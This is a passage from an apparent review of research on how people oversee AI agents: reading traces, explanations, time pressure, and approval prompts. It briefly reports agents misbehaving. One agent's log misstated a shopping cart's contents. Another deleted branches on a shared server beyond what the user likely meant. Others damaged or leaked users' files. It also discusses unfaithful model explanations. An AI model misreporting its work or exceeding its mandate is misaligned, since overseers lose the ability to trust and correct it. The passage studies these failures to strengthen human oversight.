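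Twelve of the 17 studies used participants who weren't experts in the field, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. All the studies compared less information with more, so it is often unclear whether a benefit came from the particular kind of information added or from having more information.

Later experiments mostly show benefits from transparency. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people took an average of 13.5 seconds to reach a correct decision with high transparency and 18.0 seconds with medium transparency. They also reported slightly less workload with high transparency, but their trust did not change. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) found in *Transparent systems, opaque results* that people used an imperfect decision aid's advice better when told in advance which features of a ship-collision problem it took into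 account. Showing confidence estimates beside the advice did not help. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 professional navigators interpret a collision-avoidance system. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance in that setting, but not workload.

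These results give designers good reason to show more than a bare recommendation. But the displays studied were mostly compact, and the reason for a suggestion might be three words long, whereas a language-model agent can produce a trace of thirty steps with a paragraph of commentary on each.

### Three studies of people reading traces

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites several small studies of how people read traces of an agent's work. In one, four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's work. In another, 17 developers said they oversaw agents through spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

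*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. In it, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington report three studies of Magentic-UI, the prototype described earlier, whose agents browse the web and run code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

The first study used the pizza, tuna and aquarium jobs from Mozannar and colleagues' account of the prototype, but this time the researchers checked the final results. People working with the agent made errors in one of nine completed pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes.

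In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants found out, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

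For the second study, the researchers prepared by hand three kinds of summary of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary gave the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements a right answer had to meet, with each requirement ticked or unticked. Participants judged whether each answer was right and could always open the full trace. Eight of them had taken part in the first study.

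Participants recognised wrong answers in 9 of 23 judgements (39%) with the flowchart, 12 (52%) with citations and 15 (65%) with the specification. Each design had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so one easy task could account for the whole difference. Participants were slowest with the specification, taking almost nine minutes per task compared with about six and a half for the other designs. They also went back to the full trace most often when using it, and one complained that the "context is very torn apart".

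In the third study, 12 new participants each judged four answers with a copy of the ordinary trace and four with a new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The new interface kept the full trace and also showed requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text or screenshot. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. The counts below follow from the published percentages and averages.

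| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements (of 48) | 35 | 37 |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting more right answers. Over-reliance was 46% with both interfaces, and people who missed an error were more confident in their judgement with the new one. An operator who is unsure may ask a colleague or run another test before approving a change, so extra confidence in a wrong judgement could cause harm, though the study didn't test this.

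### What twelve people can show

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that readers can compare seconds with points on a rating scale. For two separate sets of answers, it is

g = J × (new average − old average) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the two sets combined. J corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate the effect. It is roughly 1 − 3 / (4 × df − 1), where df is the total number of answers minus two.

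Participants caught 13 wrong answers with each interface, and the new interface saved 41.2 seconds on average. The pooled standard deviation (s) is 61.7 seconds, and the small-sample correction (J) is about 0.97 for 24 degrees of freedom. This gives an effect size of g = −0.65, where a negative value means less time. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, and the effect on confidence when people missed an error was 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

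These figures are all imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the time saving runs from a large saving to a slight loss, and the interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss (−0.52) to a large gain (0.94). The interval for misplaced confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the effect could be negligible or very large. Some people also gave more than one answer, so the evidence is weaker than the number of answers suggests. A study would need roughly 240 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy gain of 0.18.

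The studies therefore can't show which display is best, but they are better evidence that a particular failure happens. Ten wrong results in twelve attempts are too many to blame on one careless participant, even though the underlying failure rate for that task could plausibly be from about 52% to 98%. Participants' comments as they worked also help explain the failures, whatever the exact rate.

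Newer agents may well find the youth price. The second study used runs by GPT-4o and the third used runs by GPT-5, and newer models have since overtaken both. But the studies deliberately included some wrong answers and measured whether people caught them. Better agents would make fewer such errors, but that wouldn't make the remaining ones easier to see.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The flowchart, which put the process first, had the lowest detection rate.

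An agent can have a sensible plan and still make mistakes in carrying it out. A sensible plan for the aquarium question is to find the youth price, add up the tickets and compare the total with the passes, but this plan looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it. Summaries make such errors harder to spot because they keep the plan and leave out the details that contain the error.

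Reasonableness is also poor evidence because wrong work usually looks reasonable too. Suppose the agents at the network desk propose 2,000 changes, of which 100 are wrong, and the reasoning looks sensible for 95% of the right changes and 85% of the wrong ones. An operator who approves only the sensible-looking changes will approve 1,890, of which 85 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% to 4.5%. If a test on a copy of the network passes 95% of the right changes but only 10% of the wrong ones, about 0.6% of the changes that pass will be wrong. The test is far more informative, though the operator may find the reasoning more convincing than a "test passed" message.

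In the third study, participants often checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. The requirements could also reassure people. One participant accepted a result because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, and the researchers suspect that the green ticks added to this confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement even when the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met it, as an automatic system relying on the trace would, so a tick meant only that the agent's account included the step.

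### Showing what the agent assumed and did not find

Participants nevertheless liked the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors. An operator can't easily notice an assumption in a trace, because it often doesn't appear as a step. On the aquarium website, for example, the agent made an assumption about where the family lived just by leaving a box unticked.

The final answer also leaves out failed searches. A trace may record that the agent looked for a youth price, but the answer gives a number with no sign that the search failed. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two designs conveyed only confidence. Alternatives matter because an operator who follows the agent's links sees only the sources the agent chose. As another participant put it, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

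At 02:09, a display for agent 2's proposal might contain these entries.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement, met | A configuration change came shortly before the outage (01:40) |
| Requirement, unknown | No other fault explains the outage |
| Assumption | Every site has power, based on agent 1's note |
| Not found | Router log for 01:55 to 02:00 |
| Not tried | Current power readings from agent 4 |

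The operator can act on most of these lines immediately. The last one points to the evidence that could overturn the diagnosis. "Unknown" needs a separate mark, because a fault nobody looked for is different from one a test has ruled out.

Asking the operator about every assumption as it arises would be exhausting, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose that the interface display those that don't justify an interruption. Participants also wanted to change an assumption and have the agent redo the work, and to see the most important assumptions first. At the network desk, an assumption about power would come before one about how to group duplicate alarms, because only the first can bring down the detour if it's wrong.

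The list is hard to produce. The researchers wrote theirs by hand, and an automatic system might miss entries or mark them wrongly. A short list can also make the work look sound, although two participants took few or no assumptions as a sign that something was missing. Agent 1 would be unlikely to list "nothing relevant happened before 02:00", since it never considered the possibility. But ordinary software could read the start time from the agent's query and print it beside the result. Where possible, software should take facts such as dates, filters and sources directly from the agent's commands, rather than rely on the agent to mention them.

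### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

A display of an agent's work can be wrong. In the first study, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The log showed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Comparing the log with the cart would have exposed the error.

It is harder to tell whether a stated reason is what led to the action. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A language model generates its explanation as text, and nothing guarantees that the text describes the computation behind its choice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several works that raise this problem, including *Language models don't always say what they think* (Turpin et al., 2023). Reasoning that a model writes before it acts can also leave out something that influenced the result.

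An operator can also test whether an agent's explanation is faithful by rerunning the agent with one input changed, as in the earlier example of agent 1's note. Suppose agent 2's ticket contains a senior engineer's comment, "not sure about this one", but the agent's explanation for blaming the 01:40 change mentions only the timing. If the agent blames the change far less often once the comment is removed, the comment evidently mattered and the explanation is incomplete. Removing a reason that the agent did give produces a result that is harder to interpret. If the agent still blames the change, the stated reason may have been irrelevant, or the agent may have had other good reasons too.

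How much this matters depends on what the operator wants to know. To decide whether to approve the change, they need to know whether it is right. They can check the claims in the agent's argument one by one, and the argument can be sound even if it isn't what led the agent to propose the change. To predict what agent 2 will do in the next outage, or to prevent a mistake from recurring, the operator needs to know the actual cause. Otherwise, an engineer may correct a stated reason that had no effect on what the agent did.

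The older transparency experiments are of little help here because they mostly tested displays that researchers had designed for simulated agents. Mercado's and Wright's experiments tested whether people could use the reasons on the screen, not whether those reasons came from the process that produced the recommendation. The benefits of those displays may not carry over to a language-model agent whose reasons are plausible but incomplete.

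The three levels of transparency also differ in this respect. Software can record most of level 1, such as the commands an agent ran and the files it opened, without asking the agent. Level 3 contains predictions, and the operator can compare "traffic should return within three minutes" with what the network does. Level 2 relies most on the agent's account. An interface could show this by separating recorded facts from text the agent wrote and linking each reason to evidence. Clicking "Power ruled out" should then open agent 1's alarm query, with its 02:00 start time, rather than another paragraph by agent 2.

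## Explanations and the time they take

Opening agent 1's alarm query takes time, and at 02:09 the city is still offline. People who complain that explanations slow things down may mean any of three delays: the time the agent takes to produce an explanation, the time the operator takes to read and check it, and the time the proposed action is held up meanwhile. The harm from holding up the action depends on the fault. A minute's delay does almost no harm when the action is a routine edit on a quiet night, but it does a good deal when a detour could put 20,000 customers back online.

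For a language-model agent, writing is usually the shortest of these delays. At the speeds Long and colleagues cite, an agent writes a 200-word explanation (roughly 270 tokens) in about seven seconds, and an average adult needs nearly a minute to read it. Checking it takes longer still if the operator has to open a log or telephone a building. The agent's time matters more when it has to run new tests to support its explanation, though it can often run them while the operator is busy with something else. Most experiments on explanations have measured only the participant's time, in tasks where waiting harmed nobody.

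### What explanations add

Reading an explanation is worthwhile only if people decide better afterwards. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that in many early studies that seemed to show such an improvement, the AI was more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, so the improvement didn't show that they had understood the explanations.

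Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The studies involved 1,626 people, with around 100 in each condition of the main experiments. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

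On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence got 89% right, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer got 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain on any of the three tasks because they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. People did better when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they did worse when it was wrong. Poor explanations can't be the whole reason for the lack of gain, since highlights chosen by one of the researchers did no better than the AI's own.

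The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, explanations improved accuracy by 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Most people could have spotted most of these mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, whereas an operator may wait hours to find out or never find out.

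In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from an invented language model called Theta, whose answers were wrong half the time. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly. Participants saw Theta's answer either alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

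| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

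The best choice also depends on how often the model is right. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants did best with sources alone. If Theta had been right nine times in ten and people had behaved the same way, they would have done better with sources and an explanation, at about 74% correct against 69%. But people might well behave differently with a more reliable model.

The explanations added surprisingly little to the time participants took. Without sources, they added about two seconds when Theta was right and ten seconds when it was wrong, although an average adult needs almost half a minute to read a hundred words. Participants probably skimmed the explanation, or spent less time thinking about the question because they had an explanation.

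Participants spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened at least one source link, compared with 1.08 minutes when they opened none. When Theta was wrong, they were right more often if they had opened a link (37.0% against 24.2%), though some of this difference may arise because careful people open more links. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened one. One participant wrote, "If Theta supplied sources for its answers, I felt the answers were more credible." The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but invented or irrelevant links could give the same reassurance without supporting the answers.

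Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, followed by figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with Theta 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when a wrong explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues hadn't planned the contradictions, and three questions are too few to separate the effect of the contradictions from that of the questions themselves. It is more worrying that participants usually accepted answers even when the explanations refuted them.

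### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance on AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking much easier. The explanations in many earlier experiments didn't make it much easier. For example, checking a written explanation of an answer to a reading-comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

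They tested this in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI named an exit, and in some conditions the screen also highlighted the path to it. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall. Highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") did not reduce over-reliance compared with no explanation, because participants had to trace them onto the maze. Across two of the experiments, over-reliance fell more when the explanation took less effort to check. It also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

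Few agents can offer explanations as easy to check as these. A wrong path always crossed a wall, and the walls were on the screen independently of the AI's answer, so anyone who followed the highlighted path would find the error. Following the path was therefore close to verification. Agent 2's account of the outage gives the operator nothing similar to check it against, and the operator could follow every sentence without finding out whether the building has power.

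Sometimes an interface can make an error easy to see. If a map showed agent 5's detour overlaid on current power readings for each site, the operator could see at once that the route runs through a building without mains power. If a paragraph listed the same sites in order, the operator would have to read through it, as with written directions. The map would need readings from the equipment itself, because a map built from agent 1's note would show every site as healthy.

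Leaving explanations out to save time may weaken oversight. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and that this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors later. This opinion article gives no figures for the effect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines developers who supervise coding agents, cautions that each additional aid trades off understanding against workload and human cognitive limits. An extra panel that explains agent 2's reasoning, for example, takes attention from agent 4's power alarm.

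### What time pressure does

Few experiments have tested AI advice under time pressure. In the main experiment of *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023), 316 people had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of logical rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, always with a short reason. Some participants saw this advice at once. Others gave their own answer before seeing the advice and could then change it. For half the participants, a timer counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle and turned red when it ran out, though they could still continue.

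| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle, advice first | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Time per puzzle, own answer first | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Over-reliance, advice first | 41% | 59% |
| Over-reliance, own answer first | 36% | 44% |
| Accuracy, advice first | 77% | 74% |
| Accuracy, own answer first | 79% | 76% |

Over-reliance here includes accepting a second-best medicine, which earned half marks for accuracy. Without the timer, the two designs performed about equally well. With the timer, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster but relied on bad advice more. Their accuracy was still similar, presumably because they also accepted more good advice. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the advice first better balances accuracy and time under pressure.

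That conclusion holds only where no mistake is much worse than another. An operator whose wrong approval could cut off a town should care more about the 15 points of extra over-reliance than about the 14 seconds. Participants also had all the information they needed on one screen and could check the AI's reason against the rules, which made their job easier than the operator's.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. Over-reliance on advice shown first did not differ significantly between the two, probably because people kept up their pace after the timer was gone. If operators do the same, someone who has just dealt with an outage may keep working at that speed when approving routine changes.

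Time pressure can also make people rely on AI less. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023) studied people who answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Swaroop and colleagues report that less time before the first answer had no consistent effect, while less time to reconsider usually reduced reliance on the AI. Both results make sense if people in a hurry keep the answer they already have, which was their own in Cao and colleagues' study but is the AI's for people who see the advice first. The operator at 02:09 has no diagnosis of their own, so time pressure probably makes them more likely to accept agent 2's.

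There are hints of the same effect in professional work. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a pathology experiment in which participants received AI advice while estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, based on 280 assessments each. These are simple averages, and the difference is small enough to be cautious about. Participants' confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5, so they may not have noticed any change in how they worked.

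*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found something similar in a preliminary study of 12 people who use AI agents in everyday life. They could describe times when they had checked less carefully, but often hadn't noticed the lapse as it happened. *Offloading Score* (2026) describes as robust the evidence that time pressure increases reliance, and uses it to test a new measure of reliance. If the measure works, people given one hour to build a web application should score higher than people given four. Cao and colleagues' result suggests at least one exception to the effect of time pressure, for people who have already committed to an answer.

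### Making people stop and think

People in a hurry may keep the answer they have, so a designer can try to make them think before they accept the AI's, using what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. The interface might delay the AI's explanation, require the person to answer first, or show the advice only when the person clicks to see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations did.

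But the forcing functions also made people less likely to follow correct advice, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of the experiment. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would probably remove the pause. The pause mostly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, and they may not be the people who most need help.

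Having only over-reliant operators answer before they see the advice might save some time. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how often they accepted bad advice. Under time pressure, having the over-reliant group answer hard puzzles before seeing the advice raised their accuracy from 55% to 70%. The other group was about as accurate either way on hard puzzles, and faster when the advice came first. Over-reliance in the first half of the session predicted over-reliance in the second, but personality questionnaires predicted it poorly. An employer would therefore have to identify over-reliant operators from their decisions.

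An operator who supervises agents seldom has a first answer to give. A simple waiting period is easier to impose, but it delays good repairs as much as bad ones, and the operator can ignore the proposed repair until the wait ends.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose a "reasoning probe", which suits agents better. It is a question that appears at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" or "what evidence would change your mind?" The probe is one of many remedies in the paper, which extends Bainbridge's argument about fading skill to AI agents. The paper describes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

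To answer at 02:09, the operator only needs to identify what agent 2's diagnosis depends on, without making their own diagnosis. An honest answer would be that it depends on every site having power. After writing this down, they might look at agent 4's trace. The interface could help by opening the latest evidence about the assumption the operator names.

Mitchell and colleagues have not tested the idea, and it could easily become a formality. An operator who sees the same question forty times a night may start typing "agent's reasoning OK". A list of ready-made grounds would be faster to use, but it would let the operator tick a box without thinking, and if agent 2 wrote the list, it might well include "power confirmed". Answering also takes time. Half a minute seems reasonable for a change to a live router during an outage, but not for restarting a monitoring probe.

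### When an explanation is worth its time

A simple calculation can help a team decide when an explanation is worth reading. All the figures are invented and serve only as an illustration. On average, an explanation pays for itself if

error rate × gain in detection × cost of a missed error > reading time × cost of delay

The left side is the harm that reading the explanation prevents, and the right side is the harm that reading it causes. Suppose an operator catches 30% of wrong proposals without the explanation and 50% with it, a gain of 0.2. A missed error takes 300 minutes to repair, and the explanation takes one minute to read. If each minute of delay uses only a minute of the operator's time, the explanation is worth reading when the error rate is above 1 / (0.2 × 300), or about 1.7%. If customers are offline and each minute of delay does as much harm as losing five minutes of the operator's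 time, the break-even error rate is about 8.3%.

An agent that is wrong 5% of the time falls between these two thresholds, so its explanations are worth reading on a quiet night but not during an outage. This assumes that its error rate is no higher during an outage. It may well be higher, because unusual faults are harder to diagnose, and at 10% the explanations would be worth reading during the outage too.

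The result depends heavily on the gain in detection, and the evidence on that gain is discouraging. Theta's explanations lowered the share of its wrong answers that participants rejected, from 21.8% to 17.2%. If detection falls, this formula does not justify the explanation at any error rate. Sources without an explanation raised that share by ten points, and participants spent half a minute longer on those questions. The gain per minute is the same as in the illustration, although it comes from quiz questions and not network faults.

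The formula also leaves out correct proposals. An explanation may persuade an operator to accept a good repair they would otherwise have rejected, or it may raise groundless doubts. Participants accepted Theta's correct answers 11 percentage points more often with an explanation. At the network desk, the operator in the earlier example already accepts 98% of correct changes. If each wrongly rejected change causes a half-hour delay, even a perfect explanation could save only about 0.6 minutes per proposal by preventing these rejections. In a team whose operators reject a third of good proposals, preventing such rejections could be worth more than catching errors.

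A calculation for one decision also leaves out learning, whose benefit may appear months later. An operator who reads why a routing change isolated a city may diagnose the next outage faster, or keep some of the skill that Bainbridge expected operators to lose. Fatigue lowers the value of explanations, because an operator probably pays less attention to the fortieth of the night than to the first.

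Some minutes of delay also do more harm than others. If batteries at a site last until 02:30, waiting from 02:09 to 02:10 does little harm, but waiting from 02:29 to 02:30 may bring the site down. While the operator reads about agent 2's proposal, the other agents may be waiting for an answer, so one minute of reading can delay several agents by a minute each.

### Short summaries with detail on demand

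The obvious compromise is to layer the explanation, so that the operator sees a line or two and can open more. For agent 2's proposal, the top layer might read, "Undo 01:40 routing change. Assumes power at all sites, checked from 02:00 only." One click would open the requirements and assumptions, and a second would open the full trace.

Layering saves reading time, but most people may never get past the top layer. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened no sources. Participants opened slightly fewer sources when an explanation was also on the screen, though that difference could be due to chance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants could always open the full trace but still accepted many wrong answers. People who don't notice their attention lapsing are also unlikely to know when they need more detail.

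The top layer therefore has to contain the information most likely to change the decision. A summary that reads "Power ruled out. Routing change caused the outage" is just as short, but it leaves out the 02:00 start time, which is the only clue that something is wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation and using software to detect and highlight contradictions. At the network desk, a warning that agent 1's "no power alarms" conflicts with agent 4's alarm from 01:58 should go on the top line, ahead of any part of agent 2's argument. The software would miss some contradictions, though, and people would stop using it if it gave too many false warnings.

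### Explaining before the emergency

Operators could learn how each agent works, what it looks at and where it tends to fail before a shift, when time spent reading does much less harm than during an outage. Pharmer and colleagues found that people used an imperfect decision aid better after learning which features it took into account, which supports this approach. For example, an operator who already knew that agent 1 loads alarms only from the start of an outage would interpret "no power alarms" differently at 02:04.

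Teams can also make part of the decision in advance. Engineers might agree that an operator may undo a recent routing change once someone has confirmed that every affected site has power. At 02:09 the operator would then check one condition instead of evaluating an argument. This works for faults that resemble earlier ones. In a new kind of outage, the prepared rule may not apply, and an operator who applies it anyway will quickly make a mistake.

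Rehearsals would show whether operators can use an explanation in the time they will have. Hasty habits persisted in Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, which is a reason to include some slow practice, so that operators also learn to work without rushing.

### Acting first and explaining afterwards

If an agent can quickly undo an action, it can act at once and explain later. In the break-even formula, an easy reversal reduces the time lost to a missed error. If that loss falls from 300 minutes to 10, a one-minute explanation saves time only when the agent is wrong in more than half of cases, even if the delay does no other harm. Nobody should run an agent that is wrong so often, so for such actions the operator can read explanations afterwards or look at a sample.

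Operators who put off reading an explanation may never read it, because by then nothing depends on it. If the link came back, they may never learn that the repair worked by luck. Reading later also requires the action to be as reversible as it looks. The operator can remove a detour with one command, but if the detour overloaded a building running on batteries, that command won't bring the building back online.

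### Matching depth to consequences

Some actions justify a long explanation and others justify none. The table applies the illustration to four actions, assuming that an explanation takes one minute to read and raises the detection rate by 0.2. The error rates for router changes come from the invented track record described earlier.

| Action | Error rate | Cost of a missed error | Expected saving | Cost of reading |
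|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a probe | 5% | 5 min | 0.05 min | 1 min |
| Routine router edit | 1.25% | 300 min | 0.75 min | 1 min |
| Routing change, quiet night | 20% | 300 min | 12 min | 1 min |
| Routing change, outage | 20% | 300 min | 12 min | 5 min |

The explanation for a routing change is worth reading even during this outage. The limit is almost two and a half minutes of reading, if the gain stays the same. It is unclear whether the explanation for a routine edit is worth reading, because two errors in 160 edits are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 4.4%, a range that includes the 1.7% threshold. A cautious team would ask for explanations of routine edits until it had a longer record.

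Nobody appears to have tested explanations whose depth depends on consequences. Bansal and colleagues tested a related idea, explanations whose depth depended on the AI's confidence. When the AI was more than about 89% confident in its answer about a review, it explained only that answer. Below that, it also highlighted the strongest evidence for the opposite answer. The threshold was well placed, since seven of the AI's eight mistakes on each set of reviews fell below it. People became less inclined to follow the AI when it was unsure, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

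Bansal and colleagues suspect that doubting the AI wasn't enough, because participants still had to find the right answer themselves. An operator can have agent 4 take current power readings, which would settle the question agent 2's explanation leaves open. If each minute of delay does five minutes' harm, waiting up to a minute for a reading does no more harm than reading a page of agent 2's reasoning, and the reading is much more likely to catch the error.

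## Approving actions before they happen

Approval is the operator's consent to an action an agent proposes, given before the agent acts and usually in response to a permission prompt. For example, even after agent 4 has taken its reading, agent 2's repair doesn't run until the operator presses the button to approve it.

An approval may cover one action, a class of actions or a whole plan. Someone who approves one action, such as undoing the 01:40 routing change, can see the exact command. Someone who approves a class, such as every restart of a monitoring probe this month, consents to actions that no agent has proposed yet. Someone who approves a plan, such as checking the power, undoing the routing change and testing the city's connections, leaves the agent to choose the commands later.

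With one click, a user can approve a whole class of actions instead of a single one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows a prompt in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks to replace a word in one file. One of the possible answers is "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The command sed -i edits files in place, so a user who chooses this answer to change one word may also be letting the agent edit other files without asking.

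Refusals are ambiguous in the same way. If the operator rejects agent 2's change, agent 2 will normally look for another way to restore the city. But the operator may have objected only to that command, or to any routing change before someone confirms the power. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that interfaces let people reject either a single action or a whole approach.

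*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 products as of April 2026. Fifteen ask the user to approve actions while the agent works, 16 let the user set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let the user write policies. These counts show that companies find approval practical, but they are only weak evidence that it catches mistakes.

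### Why ask first

The main argument for approval is that some harm is permanent, so checking the work afterwards is too late. For example, a user can't recover a deleted file that has no backup or make a leaked password secret again. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, the harm was permanent in 40% and easy to undo in 31%.

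Approval also gives the operator a chance to correct a misunderstanding. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from an internal log of agents' misbehaviour in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent deleted branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and an approval prompt could have let them say so in seconds. Wang and colleagues argue that instructions are often too vague to decide such cases, and that only the person who gave the instructions knows what they meant. But that person's answer is useful only if they understand what the agent is about to do.

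Another reason to require approval is to record who is responsible. If a change cuts off a town, the approval log shows who accepted the change, when, and what was on the screen. Operators who know this have a reason to check a change before approving it. But it's unfair to hold them responsible for a fault that the prompt gave them no way to see.

### What a 93% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. It gives the figure while introducing a way to skip many prompts, and warns that repeated prompts lead to approval fatigue. Fatigue is plausible, but the 93% acceptance rate alone doesn't prove it.

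Suppose agents make 1,000 proposals, of which 70 are bad. An operator who rejects exactly those 70 has an approval rate of 93%. An operator who reads nothing and rejects 7% at random has the same rate, but approves about 65 of the 70 bad proposals. If only 10 of the 1,000 were bad, a 93% rate would mean the operator was rejecting at least 60 good proposals.

As with the 200 router changes, a team can distinguish these operators only if it has a record of which proposals were bad. Without that record, the team can at least check whether each person scrutinizes proposals less as they approve more.

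### Four hundred code reviewers

When a coding agent finishes a piece of work, it can submit a pull request, a set of edits that a person reviews before the edits join the project's code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub, by 400 people who had each done at least ten over seven months in 2025. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

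Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same period, their requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%, and their inline comments (notes attached to particular lines of code) fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

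Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does. The reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most, so they seemed to be approving more because they were looking less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on even if they look just as closely.

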